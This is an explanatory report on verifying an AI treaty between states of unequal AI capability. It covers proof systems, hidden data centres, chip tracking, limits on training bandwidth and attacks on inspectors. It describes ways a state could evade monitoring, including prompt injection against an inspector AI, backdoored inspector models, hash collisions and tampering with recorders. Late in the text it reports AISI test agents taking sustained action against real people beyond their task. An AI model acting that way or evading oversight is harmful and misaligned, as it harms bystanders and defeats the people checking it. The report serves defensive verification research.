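The obstacle is the amount of computation S needs to produce the proofs. One system, zkLLM, needs about 13 minutes on a single chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. S could not feasibly prove every request, but W needs only a random sample. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If S set aside 100 chips for proofs, they could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, W could conclude with 95% confidence that S had misreported no more than 0.028% of the day's requests. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same result, if the computation per proof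 keeps growing with model size as it has in tests so far.

These systems are not ready for a treaty. Standard versions reveal the model's architecture, which S may want to keep secret. They also calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals, and reproducing that rounding inside a proof is still unsolved. Even a perfect proof would show W only that the declared model gave the recorded answer, not whether the question broke the agreement.

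### Letting a better inspector look again

Fingerprints prevent S from changing old records, so W can re-examine them with better AI. S can improve its disguises only for future work. In the sampling example, a recognition rate of 5% gave W a 39% chance of recognising at least one illicit workload. If a new AI raises the rate to 50% two years later, re-examining the same records raises that chance to over 99%.

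This could also help when one disguise always fools the current inspector, because S can't practise against an inspector that doesn't exist yet.

The agreement would have to require S to keep the full data, since W holds only the fingerprints, and to keep the old models and software, since W could not re-run the jobs without them. The weaker W's AI is, the longer W will want S to keep everything. S will prefer a shorter period, because long storage costs money and gives future inspectors more chances to extract secrets. If S destroys the records early, W can treat this as a violation but still won't know what they contained.

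But a later inspection may not be able to undo the violation. Shavit warns that once a state has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the parameters without anyone noticing and run them on ordinary consumer hardware.

W can try to catch a run before it finishes by inspecting continuously and setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size, as Shavit suggests. A lower threshold requires more inspections. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, Shavit's method needs about 770 checks a year to catch runs of roughly 10^25 operations, and almost four times as many to catch runs a quarter of that size. W also has to carry out early inspections with the AI it has at the time.

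### What a valid proof leaves out

Like random sampling, these checks can't reveal work that S has kept out of the records by running it at an undeclared site or getting data past the taps. W needs separate evidence that the declarations are complete.

A proof also covers only the terms of the rule. Baker and colleagues note that a state might prove that it trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, or that the model scored below a limit on a test. Someone still has to decide whether such a model is safe. W can settle some questions exactly, such as whether S used a model on an approved list, but approving a new model requires judgement.

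The purpose of a job is even harder to check, and Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden aim the most difficult violation to detect. Suppose S asks such a model to look for weaknesses in the software that controls power stations. S could make the same request whether it wants to repair its own power stations or attack W's. Because S would have declared the job truthfully, every fingerprint would match and every re-run would succeed, so only the screening step could catch the violation.

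W could screen with fixed tests, human inspectors or an inspector AI. Baker and colleagues explain that whoever designs fixed tests has to anticipate everything worth looking for. Human inspectors can follow up on unexpected findings but would remember secrets, and Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI will be capable and reliable enough to replace them. The prototypes that Cankaya describes have simpler tasks. In one, built by Hausenloy and Li, a version of Claude read data on power, memory and temperature and judged whether chips were training a model or running one.

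Debate might help W examine S's explanation, but a judgement about purpose usually depends on many small clues, and Irving and colleagues point out that a debate follows one line of argument at a time. They suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and letting the other attack any part of the summary. This works if the judge can add the clues together, but it is unclear whether it works otherwise. For this part of the inspection, W's recognition rate still depends on how able its AI is. The blanket ban on cybersecurity questions would make this judgement unnecessary, but both states would also lose lawful uses.

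Theory also shows that some hidden behaviour in AI models is undetectable by any efficient inspector.

The cryptography could fail too. A commitment is secure only if S can't find two different records with the same fingerprint. Nobody has proved that current methods prevent this, and researchers have broken older ones, including MD5 and SHA-1. If S found such a weakness, it could use its control over much of the tapped traffic to prepare an innocent record and a forbidden one with matching fingerprints, run the forbidden job, and later show W the innocent record. The innocent record would still have to pass re-execution.

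A state with stronger AI may be the first to find a weakness of this kind, and it would have a strong reason to keep it secret. W could reduce the risk by requiring two fingerprints for each record, made by unrelated methods, so that S would have to break both at once. The states could also make new fingerprints of old records whenever a better method appeared, but they would have to do so before anyone broke the old one. Some zero-knowledge proofs are designed to withstand future quantum computers, though Cankaya notes that these proofs are larger.

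## Can a stronger AI help a state hide chips and data centres?

W can check S's records only for the sites S has declared. If S trains a forbidden model somewhere else, W has to find the building or the chips. S's AI can do little about the physics, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. But a capable AI could help S choose places where the heat and power use would not stand out, divide a project among many small sites, and run the front companies that buy the equipment.

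### What a large site gives away

Researchers often measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $9 billion, and its computing equipment draws 237 megawatts (MW), according to *Google Omaha*, a September 2026 entry in the public database of the research institute Epoch AI. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws roughly 691 MW, according to TechSpot's report on Epoch AI's analysis. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites. W would therefore have more time to notice the construction than the training, which takes weeks or months.

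Epoch AI uses free satellite images to see when builders clear the land for a data centre and put on the roof. It uses sharper images of the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. A small institute can do this without permission, so W doesn't need AI as good as S's to do it. Other signs of a data centre are harder for an outsider to see.

| Sign | Who can see it | How S could weaken it |
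|---|---|---|
| Construction | Anyone with satellite images | Use existing buildings |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone with sharp satellite images, or aircraft if S allows flights | Choose a factory that already needs cooling |
| Electricity use | Power companies, and W if S shares their records | Generate power on site |
| Purchases of chips and equipment | Suppliers, customs officers and readers of trade records | Buy through front companies |
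| Staff | Colleagues, families and recruiters | Employ fewer people and tell each of them less |

W's AI could help by reading documents. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden site. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. A weaker AI could probably do most of this reading, but S could stop publishing such documents once it had something to hide.

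Even a perfect map of data centres would leave questions about how they are used. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it may not know who uses a data centre, or how much they use it, because rental deals are sometimes secret.

### How small a site can S hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how these signs fade as a site gets smaller.

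| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. Their main evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records alone would not be enough to identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady 10 MW or more.

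Their estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. They could not rule out that a state could actively conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting that many under the sea. It finds this technically feasible, but so slow and expensive that it would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than cost or performance. Satellites would probably detect the heat only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and drones could do better, and maintenance work might reveal the site.

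S might be able to spread its chips across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If distant sites could train a model together, twenty sites of this size would provide 100,000 chips, and each site would draw less than the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. They argue that a state could easily afford this arrangement even if it cost 30% more than a single site. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more, so a state might not need the public grid.

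Newer chips make small sites harder to find because they need less power for the same computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart's example works out to 1.2 kilowatts per H100, and the Omaha site uses about the same per H100-equivalent today. But Epoch AI projects that Omaha will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need only 2.2 MW.

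However, dividing the project gives W more chances to find part of it. If W has a 10% chance of finding each of twenty sites, and the chances are independent, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one, so S would need to hide each site extremely well. S could use its best disguise for all twenty, but once W found one site, it would know what to look for at the others.

W would do much better with a right to inspect suspicious buildings. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings that could hold one of the twenty sites, and W may visit 100. If it chooses at random, it has about an 18% chance of visiting at least one hidden site. If its AI can narrow the list to 1,000 buildings that include only half the sites, the chance still rises to about 65%. S's AI would try to keep the hidden sites off that list, so W should also choose some visits at random.

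Inspectors would also have to look for chips hidden at declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting design information verification, which the IAEA uses at nuclear sites, to check that a data centre has no secret rooms.

### Tracking the chips from the factory

Since small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips. Inspectors would count new chips at the factory, follow them to a declared data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. If the factories had made 5 million chips and the declared sites held 4.9 million, someone would have to account for the missing 100,000. This method depends on counting and secure seals, so a capability gap matters much less than it does when W has to interpret S's explanations.

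Few companies could supply a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip, W would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

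Chips that already exist are a serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, but still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's map covers only about 15% of the chips, although it was meant to include only large sites.

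American export controls are a real-world test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends largely on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China gave a similar result.

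The cases also show how smugglers avoid checks. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. Another order, for 2,400 chips, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still includes it among the alleged smuggling cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China.

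Tracking chips might work better under an agreement. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help the United States find them. If S had signed an agreement, it would have to account for its chips and let inspectors check them. But the inspectors might face a government's intelligence service and its best AI instead of private traders.

Past smuggling could also make an honest state look guilty. If private companies had bought chips through middlemen, S's government might not know where all the chips were. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so W could not tell whether a declaration had left out 100,000. An amnesty for companies that declared their chips early might reduce the uncertainty before the agreement took effect.

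Chips that S makes itself never cross a border, so W would need inspectors inside S's factories. The inspectors would have to check the discarded chips as well as the finished ones. If a factory made a million chips a year and S falsely recorded 2% of them as defective, it would gain 20,000 working chips for a secret project. If S had to destroy every chip it rejected in front of inspectors, it could not do this, and W would not need strong AI to watch.

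S could try to build a secret factory instead. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for the most advanced AI chips are too large and complex to keep secret today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent AI might invent ways of making chips that bypass the supply chain W is watching. Such an invention would undermine chip tracking altogether, whereas a better disguise for a data centre would not.

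### How large could a secret project be?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made some of the most specific estimates for Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China move almost all AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, reports that the group expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox report in an interview summary that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

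The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate of how much AI compute China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project. That is more than seven times the compute now at Google's Omaha site, so even a small share of the world's future chips could support a large project.

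The estimate also relies on better tracking than export controls have achieved. Epoch AI's median estimate was that chips smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the upper end of the AI Futures range. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare, but the United States would still have to find most of the smuggled chips.

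According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Much of that delay comes from its lack of chips. New training methods can spread to a secret project much more easily than chips can, so Plan A strictly limits research into better methods and lets the declared projects grow mainly by adding chips.

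The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough. If every failed project were caught and punished, cheating with a 10% chance of success would be worthwhile only if S stood to gain more than nine times what it stood to lose. But one reader objected that China would benefit from slowing American progress even if its secret project never won the race. By that reasoning, S might start a secret project even if it had little chance of success.

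These estimates also depend on when the agreement begins. According to the scenario, secret projects are much more worrying if AI has already started to speed up its own development, because a hidden group could then make faster progress with the chips it has.

### Why a data limit could stop separate groups of chips from training together

Developers usually keep the chips for a large training run close together because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. In one common method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different examples. The groups regularly share their proposed changes to the parameters, called gradients, and combine them.

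Distributed training reduces the traffic between groups of chips so that distant groups can work together. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips at declared sites communicate quickly within small groups but only slowly between them. S could then use the chips for inference, which requires little traffic between groups, but could not efficiently train a large model across the groups.

Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, running on groups of 128 H100s:

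- In ordinary training, each group sends about 812 gigabytes (GB) of gradients every 6.2 seconds and receives the same amount, which requires 131 GB per second in each direction.
- In inference, a group reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this requires 85 kilobytes (KB) per second.
- With better distributed training, groups might exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. They would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second.

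Scher and Thiergart propose limiting bandwidth to 125 KB per second in each direction, about 1.5 times what inference needs. The improved training method needs 105 times as much as this limit allows, so a run that would normally take three months would take about 26 years.

This margin could shrink quickly if S's AI found better training methods.

| Further reduction in training traffic | Time for the three-month run |
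|---|---|
| None | About 26 years |
| 10-fold | About 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | About 6 months |
| 105-fold | 3 months |

A hundredfold improvement may be plausible, since the example already assumes a 10,000-fold reduction from methods published by 2024. S would have strong reason to keep a new method secret, so W might continue to rely on the published figures long after S had found a way around the limit.

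W could tighten the limit in response. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each. Even at one bit, inference would need only 5 KB per second, so the limit could fall 17-fold, to about 7 KB per second. W would regain part of its margin without needing to know S's methods. But images, audio and video need much more data than text, so groups under this limit could not easily produce them.

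The limit also needs exceptions. Loading the model into the chips' memory at 125 KB per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. S might use this connection to exchange gradients. However, a group would complete about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, and the experiments they cite tested no more than 500 steps between exchanges. The loophole is therefore probably of little use today, but a training method that tolerated much longer gaps would make it useful. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radio links, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

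S could also give each group different layers of the model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's original training, even with a hundredfold reduction in traffic.

They describe their assumptions as rough. The reduction in how often groups exchange gradients comes from experiments on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, and the compression result comes from fine-tuning, not full training. They multiplied the two improvements without evidence that both would hold in full on a model the size of Llama.

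Later work supports the general direction but not these exact numbers. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes Streaming DiLoCo, a method that sends the parameters in parts and lets the chips keep training during the exchange. Scher and Thiergart had already assumed this overlap, so the method makes their example more realistic without reducing the margin. The newsletter also describes INTELLECT-1, a distributed model with 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) still named low-bandwidth training as a trend that would make compute limits harder to enforce, but did not estimate how fast it was improving.

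*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, makes the stronger claim that a network that has linked 40 Chinese cities since December 2025 reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that training would work under Scher and Thiergart's limit, because the network uses dedicated optical fibre.

A change in how developers train models may matter more. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the computing in a future training run could go into producing text for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way, since the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Producing these attempts is inference, which the data limit allows. Only updating the parameters, a smaller part of the work, would need fast connections.

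W cannot impose a data limit at a site it has not found. Distributed training could help S avoid suspicion at such a site, because 13.1 MB per second is only about 105 megabits per second, which many office internet connections can provide. If the assumed methods worked, S could connect its secret sites without laying special cables that W might notice.

### When a violation needs fewer chips

Better training methods also reduce the computing that a forbidden model requires, each year to about a third of the year before, on the estimate given earlier. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the work chips do per unit of electricity grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100s today, a secret project would shrink at these rates as follows.

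| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with today's chips | Power with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 40 MW | 25 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 13 MW | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4.4 MW | 1.1 MW |

After about 19 months, new chips would bring the project's power use below 10 MW, the least that satellites can reliably detect. With today's chips, this would take about 27 months. Tracking new chips would therefore give W roughly another eight months, but it would not stop S from using better methods on chips it had already hidden.

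A capability gap makes this problem worse. If S's AI cut the compute needed tenfold in a year while published methods cut it only threefold, W would expect a secret project to need 33,000 H100-equivalents when S needed only 10,000. W's inspectors could count every chip correctly and still set the limit too high. The error would matter less if W cared only about staying close to the leading models, because S's declared projects would also benefit from new methods and would have many more chips than the secret one.

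States could try to restrict research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including ways to detect secret projects. But research takes less space and power than a large training run, so secret research would probably be harder to find. Astral Codex Ten argues that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, states that don't trust each other can no longer make such an agreement work.

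### People who might talk

An engineer who knows about a secret site can tell W where it is, no matter how weak W's AI is. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and that these could provide evidence about AI models, how developers built them and whether a state is secretly making chips. Whistleblowers or intelligence work would also probably reveal an attempt to combine large numbers of consumer graphics cards, which chip tracking might not cover.

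AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers people the most likely source of leaks from a secret AI project. It reports that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. An AI project could be much smaller. If each person had a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 76% for a team of 287, the size of GPT-4's, and about 14% for a team of 30.

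S could therefore gain secrecy by having AI systems do the research. It could keep only its most trusted staff and use other AI systems to watch their messages for signs of doubt. But this would mainly remove people who know what the project is for. Builders, electricians, cooling engineers, drivers and guards would still know where the equipment was. For an undeclared site, the location may be all W needs, because an inspector can visit and see whether it contains AI chips.

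A cover story could still mislead these workers. An electrician might believe a 6 MW site was a bank's data centre and report nothing. W could publish descriptions of the equipment it was looking for, offer rewards and protect people who came forward. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also monitor where AI researchers work, since several leading experts leaving their public jobs at once could be a warning sign. Scher and Thiergart note that tracking people raises problems of privacy and national sovereignty. Such departures would also be weaker evidence if AI systems had replaced most of the researchers.

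Interviews may be harder for S to manipulate than documents. S's AI could prepare a consistent story for each employee, but the employees would have to remember it and answer unexpected questions. W could interview them separately and compare small details, such as who was on duty during a power failure. W would need the right to choose whom to interview, and few witnesses would risk telling the truth unless they could leave S safely with their families.

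Spies could help W when S refuses interviews. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will fill the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure, so human sources will become more important. But it suggests that security services could also use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. If S's AI were better at making these predictions than W's AI was at evading them, W could lose sources as it came to depend on them more.

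S could also send W false witnesses. If W were allowed only three inspections a year, three convincing reports about empty warehouses could use them all up. W could reduce this risk by checking each report against satellite images and purchase records before using an inspection, though S's AI might help make the false reports match that evidence.

A builder could also raise the alarm earlier than a researcher. A researcher may not learn what a model can do until training is nearly over, and by then S could already have copied the model. A builder could report a large new site a year or more before it opened, giving W time to demand an inspection before any training began.

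## Can the stronger side deceive or break into the inspector?

S could attack the people and machines that inspect it instead of hiding a violation from them. Its targets would include the devices that record what its chips do, the computers and AI that analyze the records, and the officials who decide how to respond.

### How large an attack should W expect?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the most serious state cyber operations might grow from the equivalent of 1,000 people to 100,000 AI systems. The figure of 1,000 people comes from a 2024 study of data-centre security by Nevo and colleagues, who put the budget of such an operation at up to $1 billion. Very few states can mount one today, but Scher and Thiergart think attacks on this scale could become far more common once AI matches human experts.

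Labour could increase more than a hundredfold. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while an AI system can run for all 8,760. If each system worked at human speed, 100,000 of them would do 438 times as much work as 1,000 people.

The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative. Copies of one model may also overlook the same things, and someone still has to enter a building to swap a device. But equipment that W installs to the older standard could easily be out of date within a few years.

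The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI's progress at cyberattacks by estimating the length of task, in human experts' time, that leading models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If W needed two years to design and install a security device, the tasks models could complete would become eight times longer at the slower rate and about 34 times longer at the faster one.

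AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. The Decoder describes one of them, The Last Ones, as having 32 steps and about 20 computers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

These networks were weakly defended, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the totals at 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack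 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack because nobody responded to the intrusion, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The results also don't show that AI could evade a capable security team.

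AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, but S could do the same with its own models. W should assume that S could break into an ordinary company network, even a well-run one. But an inspection system has fewer tasks to perform than a company network, so W can leave out most of the software and connections that give an attacker a way in.

Testing S's models carries a further risk, because W would be running a possibly hostile AI on its own premises. In August 2026, AISI reported a similar incident, in which agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened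 internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its testing. S might train its models to attack the tester, which nobody had done with AISI's agents.

### Persuading inspectors and officials

Even if S can't alter the evidence, it may be able to change how people interpret it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

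AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted AI. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

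AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

The participants were online volunteers who, unlike inspectors, had no training, physical evidence or reason to be suspicious, and most of the conversations were about general policy questions. The results may apply more closely to senior officials who must decide whether a mismatched record means cheating or a broken machine. They might have little technical knowledge, and S would have a strong incentive to send them a long and plausible explanation.

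W could limit the length and number of S's explanations and require S to tie each claim to a record that W can check. W could also have S's diplomats answer questions in person, without an AI writing their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI improved the debaters by only one point, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that a diplomat briefed by an AI may be much less persuasive than the AI itself.

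The effects faded slowly. Among participants contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A secret training run could finish well before then, so W would do better to give the decision to officials who had not taken part in the conversations with S.

S might also bribe or threaten inspectors. Cankaya suggests that a state which fears corrupt inspectors could require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. He is worried about inspectors smuggling out the inspected state's secrets, but W could use the same arrangement against inspectors who ignore violations.

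### Why a rehearsed attack can still fail

S can practise its attacks in secret on copies of W's equipment, just as it can practise disguises. Cankaya accepts this but argues that S would still have to defeat every layer of defence at once each time it cheated.

To deceive W, S would have to make W's recording devices send false fingerprints and prepare innocent records that match them and pass re-execution. If S just switched the devices off, W would notice that the fingerprints had stopped arriving. If a third country's device recorded the same traffic, S would have to make that device send the same false fingerprints at the same moment.

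Suppose S must defeat four layers, and its attack on each works 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, all four attacks succeed about 66% of the time, and S has about a 0.02% chance of getting through 20 inspections. But if rehearsal raises the success rate for each layer to 99.9%, S's chance of getting through all 20 rises to about 92%.

The calculation also assumes that S has to start again at every inspection. If one successful attack gave S lasting control of all four layers, its overall chance would be 66% even without more rehearsal. W therefore needs to make it hard for S to keep control. For the optical parts, Cankaya proposes components that the states can remove at short notice and take apart in a laboratory. W could do the same with a random selection of its own recorders.

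S may prefer to tamper with equipment during manufacture or installation. Cankaya expects guards and random physical inspections to be the main protection against this, but he hasn't worked out how to secure each stage, and he calls his account of the threats underdeveloped. But S couldn't use a copy in its laboratory to predict how W's guards would behave or which device W would remove next.

### Defences that don't need a clever inspector

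Cankaya's system is designed to give an attacker as few openings as possible. The recorders have fixed circuits and ideally no software, so S can't reprogram them by sending malicious data. They divide the traffic into pieces and compute fingerprints without interpreting the content. They don't send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each state notes the time when a fingerprint arrives.

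All the complicated work happens later, in a separate room that might hold only three racks of computers. If S broke into the judging software, the fingerprints would still be intact, and W could repeat the inspection on clean machines. A small room is also easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Each state builds its own computers for this room. Cankaya would not trust any chip a state did not make itself, even after an inspection. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built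 into AI chips.

The parts that both states must trust contain no chips. A fibre splitter, for example, is little more than two glass strands fused together, and either side can examine it under a microscope. Splitters send each computer's output to both states, and one-way links let questions in without letting data out. S also converts outgoing light signals to electrical ones and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. W receives a copy of the result and can check that S didn't change the message.

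Air gaps cut the judging computers off from outside networks, so S can't control them remotely. However, no enclosure blocks every signal, such as radio waves or small changes in a power line. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden channels around S's own chips below kilobits per second. One kilobit per second is about 1/100,000 of what the improved distributed training in the earlier example required. But it could carry about 59 tokens per second, so S might still get some answers out of a forbidden model.

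*Agentic Witnessing*, a proposal that Cankaya describes, protects S's secrets by having an AI auditor read private files and answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 answers could leak no more than 250 bytes, far too little to copy a model. Even a few bits could matter, though, if W could learn from them whether S was working on a particular weapon. W's computer could also leak a bit by causing a fault on purpose, so Cankaya wants the states to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

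| Defence | What it prevents | Does it depend on the inspector AI's intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorders with fixed circuits | S reprogramming the recorder | No |
| Recording separate from judging | Loss of evidence when S breaks the judging software | No |
| Each side's own equipment | Hidden flaws in a rival's chips | No, but W must be able to make suitable chips |
| Air gaps and one-way links | Remote control, and large leaks | No |
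| One-word verdicts | Leaks of S's secrets | No, but the verdict can still be wrong |
| Several unlike inspectors | One trick fooling every inspector | Partly |
| Resistance to misleading material | S talking the inspector AI into a false verdict | Yes |

The defences marked "No" still depend on good design. S's AI might find a flaw in the design of a recorder that W's engineers and AI missed. This is less likely if the recorder is simple, because W can check a small device exhaustively. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small "sentry" rechecks a larger processor's work before releasing any output. Its design is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough for a machine-checked proof to be practical. A proof would not cover tampering by S after the device is installed, so W would still need guards.

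An inspector AI is not that simple, and S chooses much of what it reads. S could hide instructions in a file, hoping the AI would obey them, an attack known as prompt injection. Cankaya lists resistance to this as an open problem. The attack would be risky for S, though, because the fingerprints would prevent it from removing the instructions later, and a different inspector might recognise them.

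Cankaya wants the judging computers to have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that one attack can't defeat them all. It may be harder to make AI models that different from one another.

### Who builds the inspector AI?

W could train its own inspector, but that model would probably be weaker than S's. S might offer a better one, but it could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model clear any workload containing a secret signal. Existing methods often fail to find hidden behaviour, and in some cases no efficient method can. W would face the same problem if it adapted a model that one of S's companies had released publicly.

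Suppose S's model normally recognises 50% of violations but always clears the ones S has marked. W's own model recognises only 5%. In the earlier sampling example, W's model has a 39% chance of catching S's project, while S's model has no chance. W could still use S's model to raise extra alarms, as long as W never relied on that model to clear a workload. At worst, S could then make W investigate false alarms, and W could ignore the model's alarms if too many were false.

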